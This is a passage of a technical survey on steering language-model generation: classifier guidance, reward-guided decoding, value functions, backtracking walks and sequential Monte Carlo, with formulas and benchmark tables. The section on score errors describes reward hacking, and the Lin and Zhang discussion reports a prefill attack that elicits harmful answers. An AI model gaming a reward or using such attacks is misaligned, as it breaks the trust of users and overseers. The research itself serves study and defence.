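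Bayes' rule allows only h to the power of 1. In the toy case where a reply must contain "sir", h is 0.5 after "Sure" and 0.9 after "Certainly", and exact steering starts with "Sure" 45 per cent of the time. This falls to 32 per cent if we square h and to 0.4 per cent if we raise it to the power of 10. Every reply contains "sir" in all three cases, so with a perfect guide, a higher power only distorts the distribution. With a very high power, the method always chooses the token with the highest h, however low its probability under the base model.

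Increasing the strength of an imperfect guide can raise the success rate, but part of the resulting change is distortion. For this reason, Yang and Klein left the couplet and formality classifiers at their natural strength. In the topic task, the number of words they asked for acts as a strength setting. Raising it from two to eight increased the average number of held-out topic words from 0.49 to 0.76, but also increased perplexity from 39 to 57.

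A cruder method, which adds a fixed bonus to the score of every word on the topic list, degraded the text much sooner. With a list of fantasy words, doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 more than tripled the use of listed words. But the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.86 to 0.12, because the model was mostly repeating the list.

Meng and colleagues derive a way to adjust the strength that keeps to Bayes' rule. The user chooses the proportion r of texts that should have the property, and the method multiplies each token's probability by

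(r/Z) × h + [(1 − r)/(1 − Z)] × (1 − h)

before rescaling, where h is the value after the token and Z is the base model's own success rate. Setting r = Z leaves the base model unchanged, and r = 1 gives the exact rule. This setting can only weaken exact steering, so it doesn't help when the guide itself is too weak. They did not test it.

### Side effects

*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) compared the methods on steering GPT-2 toward positive sentiment. It used "neutral" prompts, which are equally likely to lead to positive or negative text, and "negative" prompts, which almost always lead to negative text. A separate sentiment classifier evaluated the results.

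| Method | Positive after neutral prompts (%) | Positive after negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 53 | 9 | 114 |
| GeDi | 86 | 27 | 124 |
| DExperts | 94 | 36 | 61 |
| FUDGE | 97 | 56 | 229 |
| DisCup | 95 | 65 | 49 |

FUDGE had the strongest effect of the four older methods, but also by far the highest perplexity. The table shows each method at only one strength setting, so that choice may explain some of the differences. Even so, the prompt matters a lot. Most methods usually failed with negative prompts, where the model has to reverse the tone in the middle of a text.

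DisCup uses the classifier only during training. The unchanged language model proposes next tokens, and the classifier scores them. Training then adjusts about ten artificial tokens, placed before the prompt, until the model gives high-scoring tokens more probability. The lower perplexity suggests that this method preserved fluency better. However, each new property requires new training.

Steering does not always reduce diversity. FUDGE's couplets contained more distinct words than the base model's, perhaps because a hard requirement pushes the model toward words it seldom uses. But when Liu and colleagues used an anti-expert without an expert, the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

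Steering one property can change others. When Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to steer a text beginning "The chicken" toward negative sentiment, the model extended "chicken" to "chickenpox" and generated text about an epidemic. Exact steering could also change the subject. If negative texts are more often about disease, the target distribution contains more texts about disease than the original distribution. To keep the subject fixed, the user has to put it in the prompt or make it part of the target property.

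A classifier may also reject acceptable text. About a fifth of Shakespeare's lines automatically fail Yang and Klein's couplet checker because they contain words missing from its pronouncing dictionary. FUDGE almost never produces such words, and training a guide on this checker would push it to avoid them. In the translation test, NADO tended to remove "hmm" and "uh" and to correct "gonna". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the formality classifier may rely on such superficial signs.

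With toxicity, such errors can suppress harmless text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a man has been rejected and the text continues "he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word. Steering away from that model makes violence less likely, but it also makes any harmless sentence that continues with "her" less likely.

The DExperts paper reports that steering cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 52 per cent to 13 per cent with DExperts and 22 per cent with GeDi, according to an automatic classifier. Because such classifiers rely partly on spurious features, as the paper notes, human judges also compared the texts. They judged the steered texts less toxic than the originals more often than the reverse, and rated them equally fluent. The paper does not measure how much harmless text the steering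 suppressed.

### Conversations for language learners

Future discriminators also work with larger and more recent models. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to make Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, generate simple Japanese. They trained a classifier to predict a sentence's difficulty from its beginning, using the five-level scale of the Japanese Language Proficiency Test. During generation, the classifier scores the 50 most likely next tokens.

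Six students, mostly beginners, held a six-turn conversation with each of four versions of the chatbot. With a simple prompt asking for easy language, they understood 39 per cent of the replies. A detailed prompt with level descriptions and vocabulary raised this to 58 per cent, as did generating five replies and choosing the easiest. With FUDGE, they understood 83 per cent, and they rated its replies as more natural than those from either prompt. Each percentage is based on at most 36 replies to the same six students, so the exact values are uncertain.

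The prompted versions also became harder to understand as the conversations went on. FUDGE did not show this drift, presumably because the classifier acts on every token, while a prompt's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. In a larger test, with a second language model as the student, the proportion of words above the target level fell only from 15.7 to 13.3 per cent. The small study may therefore have overstated the benefit for real beginners, or the benefit may depend on which words the classifier removes.

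Jin and colleagues combined the two scores as λ × classifier + (1 − λ) × base model, and used λ = 0.8 with the students. This gives the classifier four times the weight of the base model, and λ = 0.9 gives it nine times the weight. They found that fluency fell sharply above 0.9, and suspect that it did not fall sooner because they considered only the 50 most likely tokens.

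## What happens over a long text when the classifier or reward model is slightly wrong?

In recent work, the guide is usually a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers typically train it on pairs of complete answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Reward-guided decoding multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token v by

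exp(w × r(prefix + v))

and rescales, where r is the reward model's score and the weight w sets the strength. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give this as the common form of the method. Its versions differ mainly in how they obtain a score for an unfinished text.

If the target distribution weights finished texts by exp(w × r), where r is the reward, sampling from it exactly requires the value function V, the expected weight of the finished text given the prefix. Reward-guided decoding instead weights each candidate token v by exp(w × r(prefix + v)). Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that token-level methods do not sample from the target, because the right probabilities would require averaging over everything the base model might write next.

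### Scoring an unfinished answer

A reward model trained on complete answers scores a prefix as though the answer ended there. If a language model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is" are both good beginnings, but the reward model may score the second far lower because it is not yet an answer.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by steering two small models at every token, on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. ARGS, an early method, applies the reward model directly to the prefix. Transfer Q* writes several more tokens and then scores the longer text. The other two methods use value functions that Hu and colleagues trained. A separate reward model scored the finished answers, and higher scores are better.

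| Guide | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.5 | 1.8 | −21.2 | −18.0 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −9.6 | −17.3 | −18.1 |
| Transfer Q* | −4.5 | −2.9 | −18.4 | −18.7 |
| Value function, usual training | 13.0 | 3.1 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Value function, new training | 16.3 | 5.5 | −3.8 | −8.5 |

On ordinary instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q* scored lower than unsteered generation. The judge belongs to the same Skywork series as the reward models that steered the text, so they probably rate most finished answers similarly. ARGS therefore lowered nearly the same score it was meant to raise, which suggests that the reward model scored the prefixes inaccurately.

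Scoring prefixes directly can sometimes help. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) ran ARGS on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong reward model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 44 to 51 per cent. With a three-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 37.3 per cent.

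### Fitting a value function

The usual remedy is to use regression to train a second network, called a value function, to predict a finished answer's score from each of its prefixes. Ideally, the base model writes the training answers. Hu and colleagues took their training answers from existing collections, so their value function may be poorly matched to the base model, as FUDGE's formality classifier was.

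They object that this training gives every prefix of an answer the same label, however little that prefix contributed to the score. With unlimited data the labels would average out, but in their tests the network assigned almost the same value to every position after the first few, so it would hardly distinguish between candidate tokens when guiding generation.

Their alternative requires only that the network's predictions, averaged over all prefixes of an answer, match the answer's score. The predictions can therefore differ from token to token, and this version steered better, as the last row of the table shows. However, many different sets of predictions have the right average, so even unlimited data would not identify V. The improvement is still consistent with the exact rule, in which only the ratios between candidates matter.

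### Small errors that add up

Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when a guide is close but not equal to V. Their first counterexample uses the earlier model that picks a, b or c at random and must avoid c. With exact steering, the model would write a and b half the time each. Here the guide equals V except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε, so the model writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 when ε is 0.1.

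Every text is still valid, and no single choice is far off. But the average number of a's rises in proportion to the length n, by roughly εn/4, while the normal variation in that number grows only with √n. The longer the text, the more clearly the surplus stands out. For ε = 0.1, a normal approximation gives:

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
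|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√n until it nears its maximum. A guide for texts a hundred times as long would therefore have to be ten times as accurate to keep the distance the same.

In the second counterexample, the guide ignores the last token of any text it reads and returns the exact value of the rest. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target weights each text by e raised to the number of ones, so a model steered exactly would write a one 73 per cent of the time. But the guide gives "0110" and "0111" the same value, that of "011". Rescaling removes this shared factor, so the model still writes ones half the time.

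The steering has no effect, even though the guide's value is never off by more than a factor of 1.9. A trained guide may well behave like this, because some positions are harder to judge than others. For example, it is often easier to tell that a sentence has gone wrong after its last word than just before it.

### When errors do not build up

Call the guide's value G. Steering token by token gives a finished text w = w₁ … wₙ the probability

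P(w) × [G(w₁) / A(start)] × [G(w₁w₂) / A(w₁)] × … × [G(w₁ … wₙ) / A(w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

where A(prefix) is the average of G(prefix + v) over the base model's next tokens, which is what rescaling divides by. If A and G are equal for every unfinished prefix, the intermediate terms cancel and leave P(w) × G(w) / G(start). The guide's mistakes about unfinished prefixes then have no effect of their own. If G is also within a factor of 1 + ε of V everywhere, each text's probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its target probability, however long the text is.

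Rohatgi and colleagues call such a guide consistent. It is the exact value function of a different target, which weights finished texts by G(w). The guide that overrates a is inconsistent. After a prefix ending in b, for example, A is 1 + ε/2 times G, and similar mismatches occur at every step.

Ordinary regression does not push a guide toward consistency, but Meng and colleagues' training penalty for NADO does. A guide is automatically consistent if G is defined as a second language model's probability for the prefix divided by the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency explains why guides designed to have it have seemed to steer better than guides fitted by regression, even though the consistent guides may be harder to learn.

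### A walk that can delete tokens

Their own remedy accepts an inconsistent guide and changes how the text is written. VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, can remove the last token as well as add one:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Give each possible next token the weight P(v | prefix) × G(prefix + v), as in ordinary guidance.
3. Give the deletion of the last token the weight G(prefix).
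4. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is finished, and otherwise start again.

For a finished text, the only option is to delete the last token, and G is the true score instead of a prediction. The version in the proofs also leaves the text unchanged half of the time, for technical reasons.

We can see why the results follow the target distribution by picturing all prefixes as a tree in which a line joins each prefix to its extensions by one token. We give the line between a prefix and prefix + v the thickness P(prefix + v) × G(prefix + v), where P is the probability that the base model writes a given prefix. Multiplying all the weights in steps 2 and 3 by P(prefix) gives the thicknesses of the lines that meet at that prefix, so VGB follows each line with probability proportional to its thickness.

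In the long run, a random walk of this kind visits each point in proportion to the total thickness of the lines that meet there. A finished text has only one line, whose thickness is the text's base probability times its true score, as the target distribution requires. Mistakes about unfinished prefixes change how much time the walk spends on them, but not the relative frequencies of finished texts. The method generalises a random walk published by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum in 1989, which turns rough counts of a problem's solutions into accurate random samples of them.

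The late guide shows how deletion helps. Its values for the next candidates reflect a digit only once the model has written that digit. This is too late to help choose the digit, but the formula can still use the information to delete it. Away from the ends of the text, the formula deletes a zero 65 per cent of the time and a one only 41 per cent.

Backtracking requires extra steps. If the guide is exact, adding and deleting have equal total weight, so the walk moves back and forth and needs on the order of n² steps to reach length n (n² is a million for a text of 1,000 tokens). Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about n² steps are enough when the guide is within a constant factor of V everywhere. Restarts can raise the total to n³, but a known modification reduces it to n².

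The proof also requires the true score at the end of the text. Without it, VGB cannot converge to the target, although the errors still do not multiply with length. If the guide's relative errors are small on average over the target's prefixes but not at every prefix, VGB is guaranteed only to give most typical texts from the target a probability that is not drastically too low.

Even this weaker guarantee requires more than a low squared error. In one of their constructions, the base model almost always starts with a one, while half of the target's texts start with a zero, and those nearly always follow one hidden sequence. The guide contains no information about that sequence. Its average squared error is still tiny, because the base model rarely starts with a zero and the target rarely leaves the sequence. No algorithm that relies on just this guide and the base model can find the hidden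 sequence except by luck.

### How VGB performed

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished text it reached. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the results.

They trained a small language model on balanced brackets of length 32, of which 80 per cent were square and 20 per cent round. They then asked it to complete a 16-bracket beginning made only of round brackets, which it had seldom seen, and fitted a value function to 10,000 of its attempts. In this test, no method had access to the true score. They drew 3,000 completions with each of these methods:

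| Method | Average steps | Correct (%) | Different correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Guidance token by token | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Highest-valued of 8 sampled tokens | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| Highest-valued of 32 sampled tokens | 544 | 92.6 | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

VGB was correct far more often than ordinary guidance and its outputs were just as varied, but it took 23 times as many steps. Always taking the highest-valued token was also accurate but eliminated nearly all variety. The momentum version of VGB tends to keep adding or keep deleting tokens instead of switching at random, and it offered the best compromise on this task.

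A second test compared the methods with the target distribution, using 12 unusual beginnings and the true score at the end. It measured error in where opening brackets appeared in the completions. This error averaged 0.39 for ordinary guidance and 0.25 for VGB, which did better on all 12 beginnings. The momentum version was no better than ordinary guidance. Rejection sampling is exact, and at this length VGB took only about a third fewer steps, averaging 416 against 604. VGB's advantage should grow with length, since the number of steps rejection sampling needs can rise exponentially.

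They also built a task in which the right choice depends on whether the number of ones among the last few digits is odd or even, a rule that neural networks learn slowly. The result is easy to see one token later. Midway through training, the guide could judge the easy positions but not the hard ones, much like the late guide in the counterexample. During this period, VGB found valid texts faster than ordinary guidance, even including the time it spent on deletions.

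The benefit was smaller with an ordinary language model. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a test for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and ordinary guidance both used a trained guide and checked the finished test, so all the output was valid. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but this difference is only about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of items they used and in how many different tests they wrote.

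VGB can also work without a trained guide. To generate 32-token sentences without the letter e, Rohatgi and colleagues gave each valid prefix the value α raised to the number of tokens remaining. In VGB, α controls how readily the walk deletes tokens, while under an ordinary mask it has no effect. The base model wrote 6 valid sentences in 10,000 attempts. Across a broad range of α values, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, one of which contained the misspelling "hamburgars".

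### Steering at fewer positions

Other researchers use guides less often because they are imperfect. In the first counterexample, steering at only a fifth of the positions would reduce the accumulated error from about ε√n to ε√(n/5), or by more than half. The other positions would keep the base model's faults, so the result depends heavily on which positions one steers.

Hu and colleagues steer only where the base model is uncertain. At each position, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, they use the value function to reweight the most likely candidates. Otherwise, they leave the base model's distribution unchanged. In their experiments, choosing positions by entropy worked better than steering at random positions, steering only at the beginning, or using either of two signals based on the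 model's attention to earlier tokens.

The method's developers report that steering between 20 and 80 per cent of the tokens gave the best balance between reward and computation, and that steering more could make the answers worse. For Qwen3 base models, steering 20 per cent was enough in some settings to match or exceed the versions trained to follow instructions. When combined with drawing several answers and keeping the best, the method reached the same quality with a third to a sixth of the model runs. These results are the developers' own, and the scores came from reward models.

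The exact rule applies even where the model is confident. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.99, but only 1 per cent of the texts that follow it succeed, while all texts that follow the alternatives succeed. Exact steering would cut that token's probability to about one half. A method that steers only where entropy is high would leave it at 0.99. Restricting steering in this way is a sensible way to save computation, but it misses the model's confident mistakes.

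Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, decide when to intervene using a predicted value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. They mask every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If all the likely tokens are above the threshold, the text is almost the same as the base model's.

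With an exact guide, they can limit how often the filter disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the proportion of safe answers disturbed is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For a model that is safe 95 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3 per cent of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 1.3 per cent. These bounds hold because, among answers that end safely, the odds that the answer will turn out unsafe stay the same on average from one token to the next, so the chance that they ever reach k times their starting value is at most 1/k.

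The bound no longer holds when a trained network estimates the value. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate set of safe answers to choose the threshold, so that the filter interferes with at most a specified share of them.

A threshold also reacts differently to errors than a method that reweights tokens. Suppose the estimates are off by at most 0.1. If a method multiplies each token's probability by exp(10 × value), these errors can shift up to 46 per cent of the probability at a single step. With a threshold, they change nothing unless some token's value is within 0.1 of the threshold. If many tokens are that close, the threshold can be more sensitive to errors than the reweighting. These comparisons apply to the choice of one token and don't show how errors accumulate over a text.

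Like any mask, the filter ignores differences among the tokens it keeps. With a threshold of 0.5, it treats a token with a value of 0.55 like one with 0.99, so some answers will still be unsafe. Einbinder and colleagues accept this in exchange for fewer changes to the base model's output. They report that on several datasets their method balanced safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model better than earlier methods did.

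Lin and Zhang also intervene when entropy is high, but more forcefully. They use the reward model's gradient to estimate which token in the whole vocabulary would raise the reward most, and insert it even if the base model gives it a very low probability. The base model then generates text until the next high-entropy position. The method tries each segment a few times, with a new inserted token each time, and keeps the version with the highest reward.

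They tested this with an attack that starts the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 54 per cent of the time without steering, 43 per cent with ARGS, 34 per cent when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and 26 per cent with the inserted tokens. Inserted tokens made up about 10 per cent of the text at the setting they recommend. When they raised the entropy threshold until only 3 per cent of the tokens were insertions, the rate rose to 38 per cent.

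On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 44 to 54 per cent. Choosing the best of several segments without using the gradient reached 53 per cent, so the inserted tokens contributed little there. They helped much more under attack, where the base model rarely writes a good continuation on its own. The method took 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for choosing the best of 64 answers and 1,455 for ARGS. On a task with short answers, it was slower than both.

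### When the score itself is wrong

Better sampling cannot correct a reward model that gives high scores to bad finished answers. VGB, for example, assumes that the final score is correct. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the language model's answers has a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores at 2, while every good answer scores 1. If a method samples perfectly from the target, which weights each answer by exp(w × r), where r is the score and w is the strength of the guidance, flawed answers make up 0.3 per cent of its output at w = 1, 13 per cent at w = 5 and 96 per cent at w = 10. Stronger guidance therefore makes the output depend more on the reward model's errors, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

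The clearest measurement in these papers comes from Lin and Zhang, who had a reward model pick the best of between 2 and 48 finished answers to MMLU-Pro questions. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer's reward kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. With their own method, accuracy kept improving as they allowed more attempts per segment, up to eight. They attribute this to choosing among only a few candidates at a time, which makes the reward model less likely to pick one it overrates.

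The bracket experiment hints at a similar effect for single tokens. When the method picked the highest-valued of 8 sampled tokens, 97.5 per cent of the texts were correct. When it picked from 32, only 92.6 per cent were correct, and all the correct texts were identical. Choosing from more tokens made the output follow the guide more closely, including its errors.

Keeping the output close to the base model limits the damage. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related technique that adds vectors to the model's last hidden layer. The paper defines oversteering as changes so large that they distort the token probabilities and lower text quality, and notes that an imperfect reward can make it worse. Its method penalizes an approximation of the KL divergence from the base model. The method achieved the highest average reward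 in six of seven combinations of model and task. High reward alone could also be a sign of reward hacking, but its coherence and diversity scores remained similar to those from choosing the best of several unsteered answers.

Chittepu and colleagues address a different problem: a reward for helpfulness may ignore harm. They subtract a multiple of a second model's harm score, using a small sample of prompts to choose the multiple that keeps average harm within a set limit. The calculation holds for the target distribution over complete answers, but is only a heuristic when the combined score guides single tokens. In their tests, choosing among complete answers balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

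## What do resampling and search add to choosing one token at a time?

A mask or a classifier steers a single text, so if the model samples a bad token, the rest of the text has to continue from it. Methods that generate several texts for the same prompt can compare them and keep the better ones. Sequential Monte Carlo does this while the texts are still incomplete. Other methods revise complete texts, and older search methods look for the single best text.

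### A population of partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo starts with N copies of the empty text, called particles, each with a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps until every particle is finished:

1. Propose. Each unfinished particle draws its next token from a proposal, a distribution that is easy to sample from, such as the base model under a grammar mask.
2. Weight. The method multiplies the particle's weight by the base model's probability for that token, divided by the proposal's probability for it.
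3. Resample. The method draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then makes all the weights equal.

When the proposal is a mask, the factor in step 2 is the unmasked mass m. A finished text's weight is therefore m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, the number that masking divided its probability by. In the two-string example, masking produces "a" 60 per cent of the time and "ba" 40 per cent, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01. Multiplying each frequency by its weight gives 0.06 and 0.004, which rescale to the target distribution of 93.75 and 6.25 per cent.

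The calculation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles, because we can choose only among texts the particles have produced. If we use two particles and both begin with b, the result is "ba" whatever their weights are. When we pick one finished particle in proportion to its weight, we get "ba" 40 per cent of the time with one particle, 20 per cent with two and 7.3 per cent with ten.

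For real texts the number can be far larger. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a result for importance sampling, the simpler method that weights texts only after they are finished. The number of particles this method needs for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal, roughly doubling with each additional bit. Resampling helps by dropping unpromising texts early and spending the computation on better ones.

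Resampling too often reduces variety among the particles, so most implementations resample only when the weights have become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal weights give 10. If one particle has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.1, the result is about 3.31. A typical rule is to resample when the effective sample size is below a third of the number of particles, which is 3.33 here, so these weights would just trigger resampling.

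In this case the heavy particle would make up about half of the new population. The copies can continue differently, but they share all the text generated so far. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one ancestor, so that all ten finished texts have the same first half. If that half turns out to be a mistake, no particle has an alternative. VGB can delete tokens to undo such a mistake, but ordinary sequential Monte Carlo never revises a particle's existing text.

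### What the weights contribute

Weights can include more than the correction for a mask. Loula and colleagues use them for checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Once a particle has its next token, one check per particle is enough, and the result multiplies the weight. They tested this on four tasks:

- Stating a robot's goal in a formal planning language. The check simulates the plan that comes with the task and compares the outcome with the goal written so far.
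- Writing a drug-like molecule as a string. The check asks a chemistry library whether the partial molecule is possible.
- Writing Python for data science. The check runs the complete statements on a test case and looks for errors.
- Translating questions into SQL, using the Spider collection. The check confirms that each column belongs to one of the queried tables.

For Python, they resampled after each line instead of after each token, to compare programs at similar stages. The table gives average scores with ten particles. The molecule scores measure drug-likeness from 0 to 1, and the other scores are proportions of correct answers.

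| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Mask | 0.09 | 0.19 | not used | 0.56 |
| Mask and correcting weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | not used | 0.60 |
| Mask, weights, slow checks and resampling | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The data science task had no mask because its base model already wrote grammatical Python. On the other three tasks, correcting the mask's distortion gave a small gain on two and none on goals. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort less in such tasks than in ordinary prose. The large gains on goals and molecules came after they added the slow checks and resampling. Simulating the plan adds information about the answer that no grammar contains, so the last row does not measure the benefit of faithful sampling alone.

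Resampling made better use of the checks. On three of the four tasks, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as importance sampling did with ten times as many particles. The slow checks seldom added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many of them have nothing new to examine until the end of a statement or clause.

The weights can also help in judging which answer to trust. Loula and colleagues grouped particles with equivalent answers and added up their weights. An answer's total weight had a correlation of 0.81 with its correctness on SQL and 0.37 on data science. A weight reflects how plausible a program is under the base model, and the 0.37 correlation means that plausible data science programs were often wrong.

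### Weights without a full mask

The correction requires m, and getting m from a mask requires checking the whole vocabulary. This is fast for a grammar, but an arbitrary program that checks partial texts can take seconds per text. Drawing and checking one token at a time, as the type-checking engine for TypeScript does, avoids checking the whole vocabulary but doesn't provide m.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, estimate it from a few extra draws:

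1. Draw tokens from the base model, removing each forbidden one, until a permitted token comes up. Keep that token. Call the total base probability of the removed tokens ψ.
2. Go on drawing from the tokens that remain, again removing forbidden ones, until a permitted token comes up a second time. Discard it.
3. Count the forbidden tokens drawn in both rounds, n, and estimate m as (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

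Suppose one token is forbidden and has a probability of 0.6, so m is 0.4. If the forbidden token comes up in the first round, the estimate is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If it comes up only in the second round, the estimate is 1 / 2, and if it never comes up, the estimate is 1. These cases have probabilities of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, so the average estimate is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.4. None of these estimates equals m, but sequential Monte Carlo still converges to the target if the weights are right on average.

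The method usually checks two or three tokens per step. It takes longer only when the base model strongly prefers forbidden tokens, so a better base model makes it faster. On a task where strings had to match a pattern, drawing and checking tokens took 0.13 seconds per string and was as accurate as a full mask, which took 6.9 seconds.

Lipkin and colleagues then compared three ways of using such checks on five tasks. In the table, "checked tokens" means a single text sampled from the same distribution that masking would produce. "Filtered particles" draws tokens freely from the base model and gives zero weight to any particle that breaks the rule.

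| Task | Base model | Checked tokens | Filtered particles (10) | Checked and weighted particles (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Goals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Molecules | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Patterns | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The weighted particles did better than a single checked text in three tasks and made no difference for molecules and patterns. For molecules and patterns, the check allows a prefix only if some valid text begins with it. In the other three tasks, the check can miss a dead end, and a population then helps because other particles survive. This probably explains much of the gain on JSON, where the score measures only whether the document is valid. A distorted choice among valid texts would not lower the score for JSON or patterns.

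The gain also takes more time. Running five weighted particles took 5.3 seconds per SQL query, compared with 1.1 for a single checked text, and 10.5 seconds per JSON document, compared with 3.8. The programs were unoptimised Python, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

### A forecast from a small model

When sequential Monte Carlo uses a mask as its proposal, it can penalize a bad token only after sampling it. A proposal that also accounts for the text still to come should need fewer particles, and the hidden Markov models described earlier can provide the necessary forecast. GeLaTo, the first system of this kind, handled only keyword constraints. Its successor, Ctrl-G, required constraints to be expressed as a deterministic automaton.

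Dang and colleagues extended the approach to nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones, and used it inside sequential Monte Carlo. They generated two million samples from the base model, which took about two hours on one graphics processor, and trained a hidden Markov model on them in 0.2 to 3 hours. They then multiplied this model with the automaton. The product gives the total probability of all valid endings under the hidden Markov model, instead of the zeros and ones in the length-aware mask's table.

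The proposal for the next token v is then proportional to

P_base(v | prefix)^u × P_small(v | prefix, success)^(1−u)

where u is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers tune. They tested it on 500 questions from Spider with these results, as percentages of queries that returned the right answer:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
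| Length-aware mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Look-ahead by a hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, look-ahead beat the ordinary mask by 1.9 percentage points, but 1.8 of those points came from the length-aware mask, which uses no forecast. With four particles, the forecast added 1.1 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these differences is conclusive.

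The forecast also slows generation. On the function-calling task, generation with the forecast took 3.1 times as long as without constraints when the hidden Markov model had 1,024 states, and 10.2 times as long when it had 16,384. With the length-aware mask, it took 1.1 times as long. For SQL with eight particles, these results give little reason to use the forecast.

With a single particle, look-ahead did worse than either mask. Some of the difference may be chance, but look-ahead with one particle didn't help on the function-calling task either. On that task, 66.4 per cent of calls were correct with an ordinary mask, 65.4 per cent with the small hidden Markov model and 66.5 per cent with the large one. With 16 particles, the figures were 69.7, 71.5 and 71.6 per cent.

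Dang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may come from their formula. The exact rule would multiply the base model's probability for a token by the chance of success after it. P_small(v | prefix, success) combines this chance with the small model's own probability for the token. Suppose the base model gives one column name a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both are equally likely to lead to valid SQL. The exact rule leaves these probabilities unchanged. But if the small model gives the names 0.3 and 0.7, and u is one half, the proposal lowers the first probability from 0.9 to 0.66.

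With several particles, step 2 corrects the proposal's skew. A particle with the first name gets a factor of 0.9 / 0.66 = 1.36, and one with the second gets 0.1 / 0.34 = 0.30. A single particle has no other weights to be compared with, so the text comes straight from the skewed proposal.

The SQL automaton may add to the problem if it is nondeterministic, because the same text can then follow several accepting paths, and the product counts it once for each path. Some queries therefore get a higher probability for reasons unrelated to either language model. The weights correct this too, but again only if there are other particles.

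Dang and colleagues also used the forecast in the weights for a different task, writing sentences that contain given keywords. They multiplied each particle's weight by the small model's estimate of the probability that the finished sentence would contain the keywords. Resampling could then favour a promising beginning before the keywords appeared, and the output improved with fewer particles than under the ordinary mask.

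### Revising complete texts

The Markov chain sampler of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, which cuts a complete valid text and writes a new ending under a mask, avoids judging unfinished texts. If x is the current text and y the new one, it accepts y with probability

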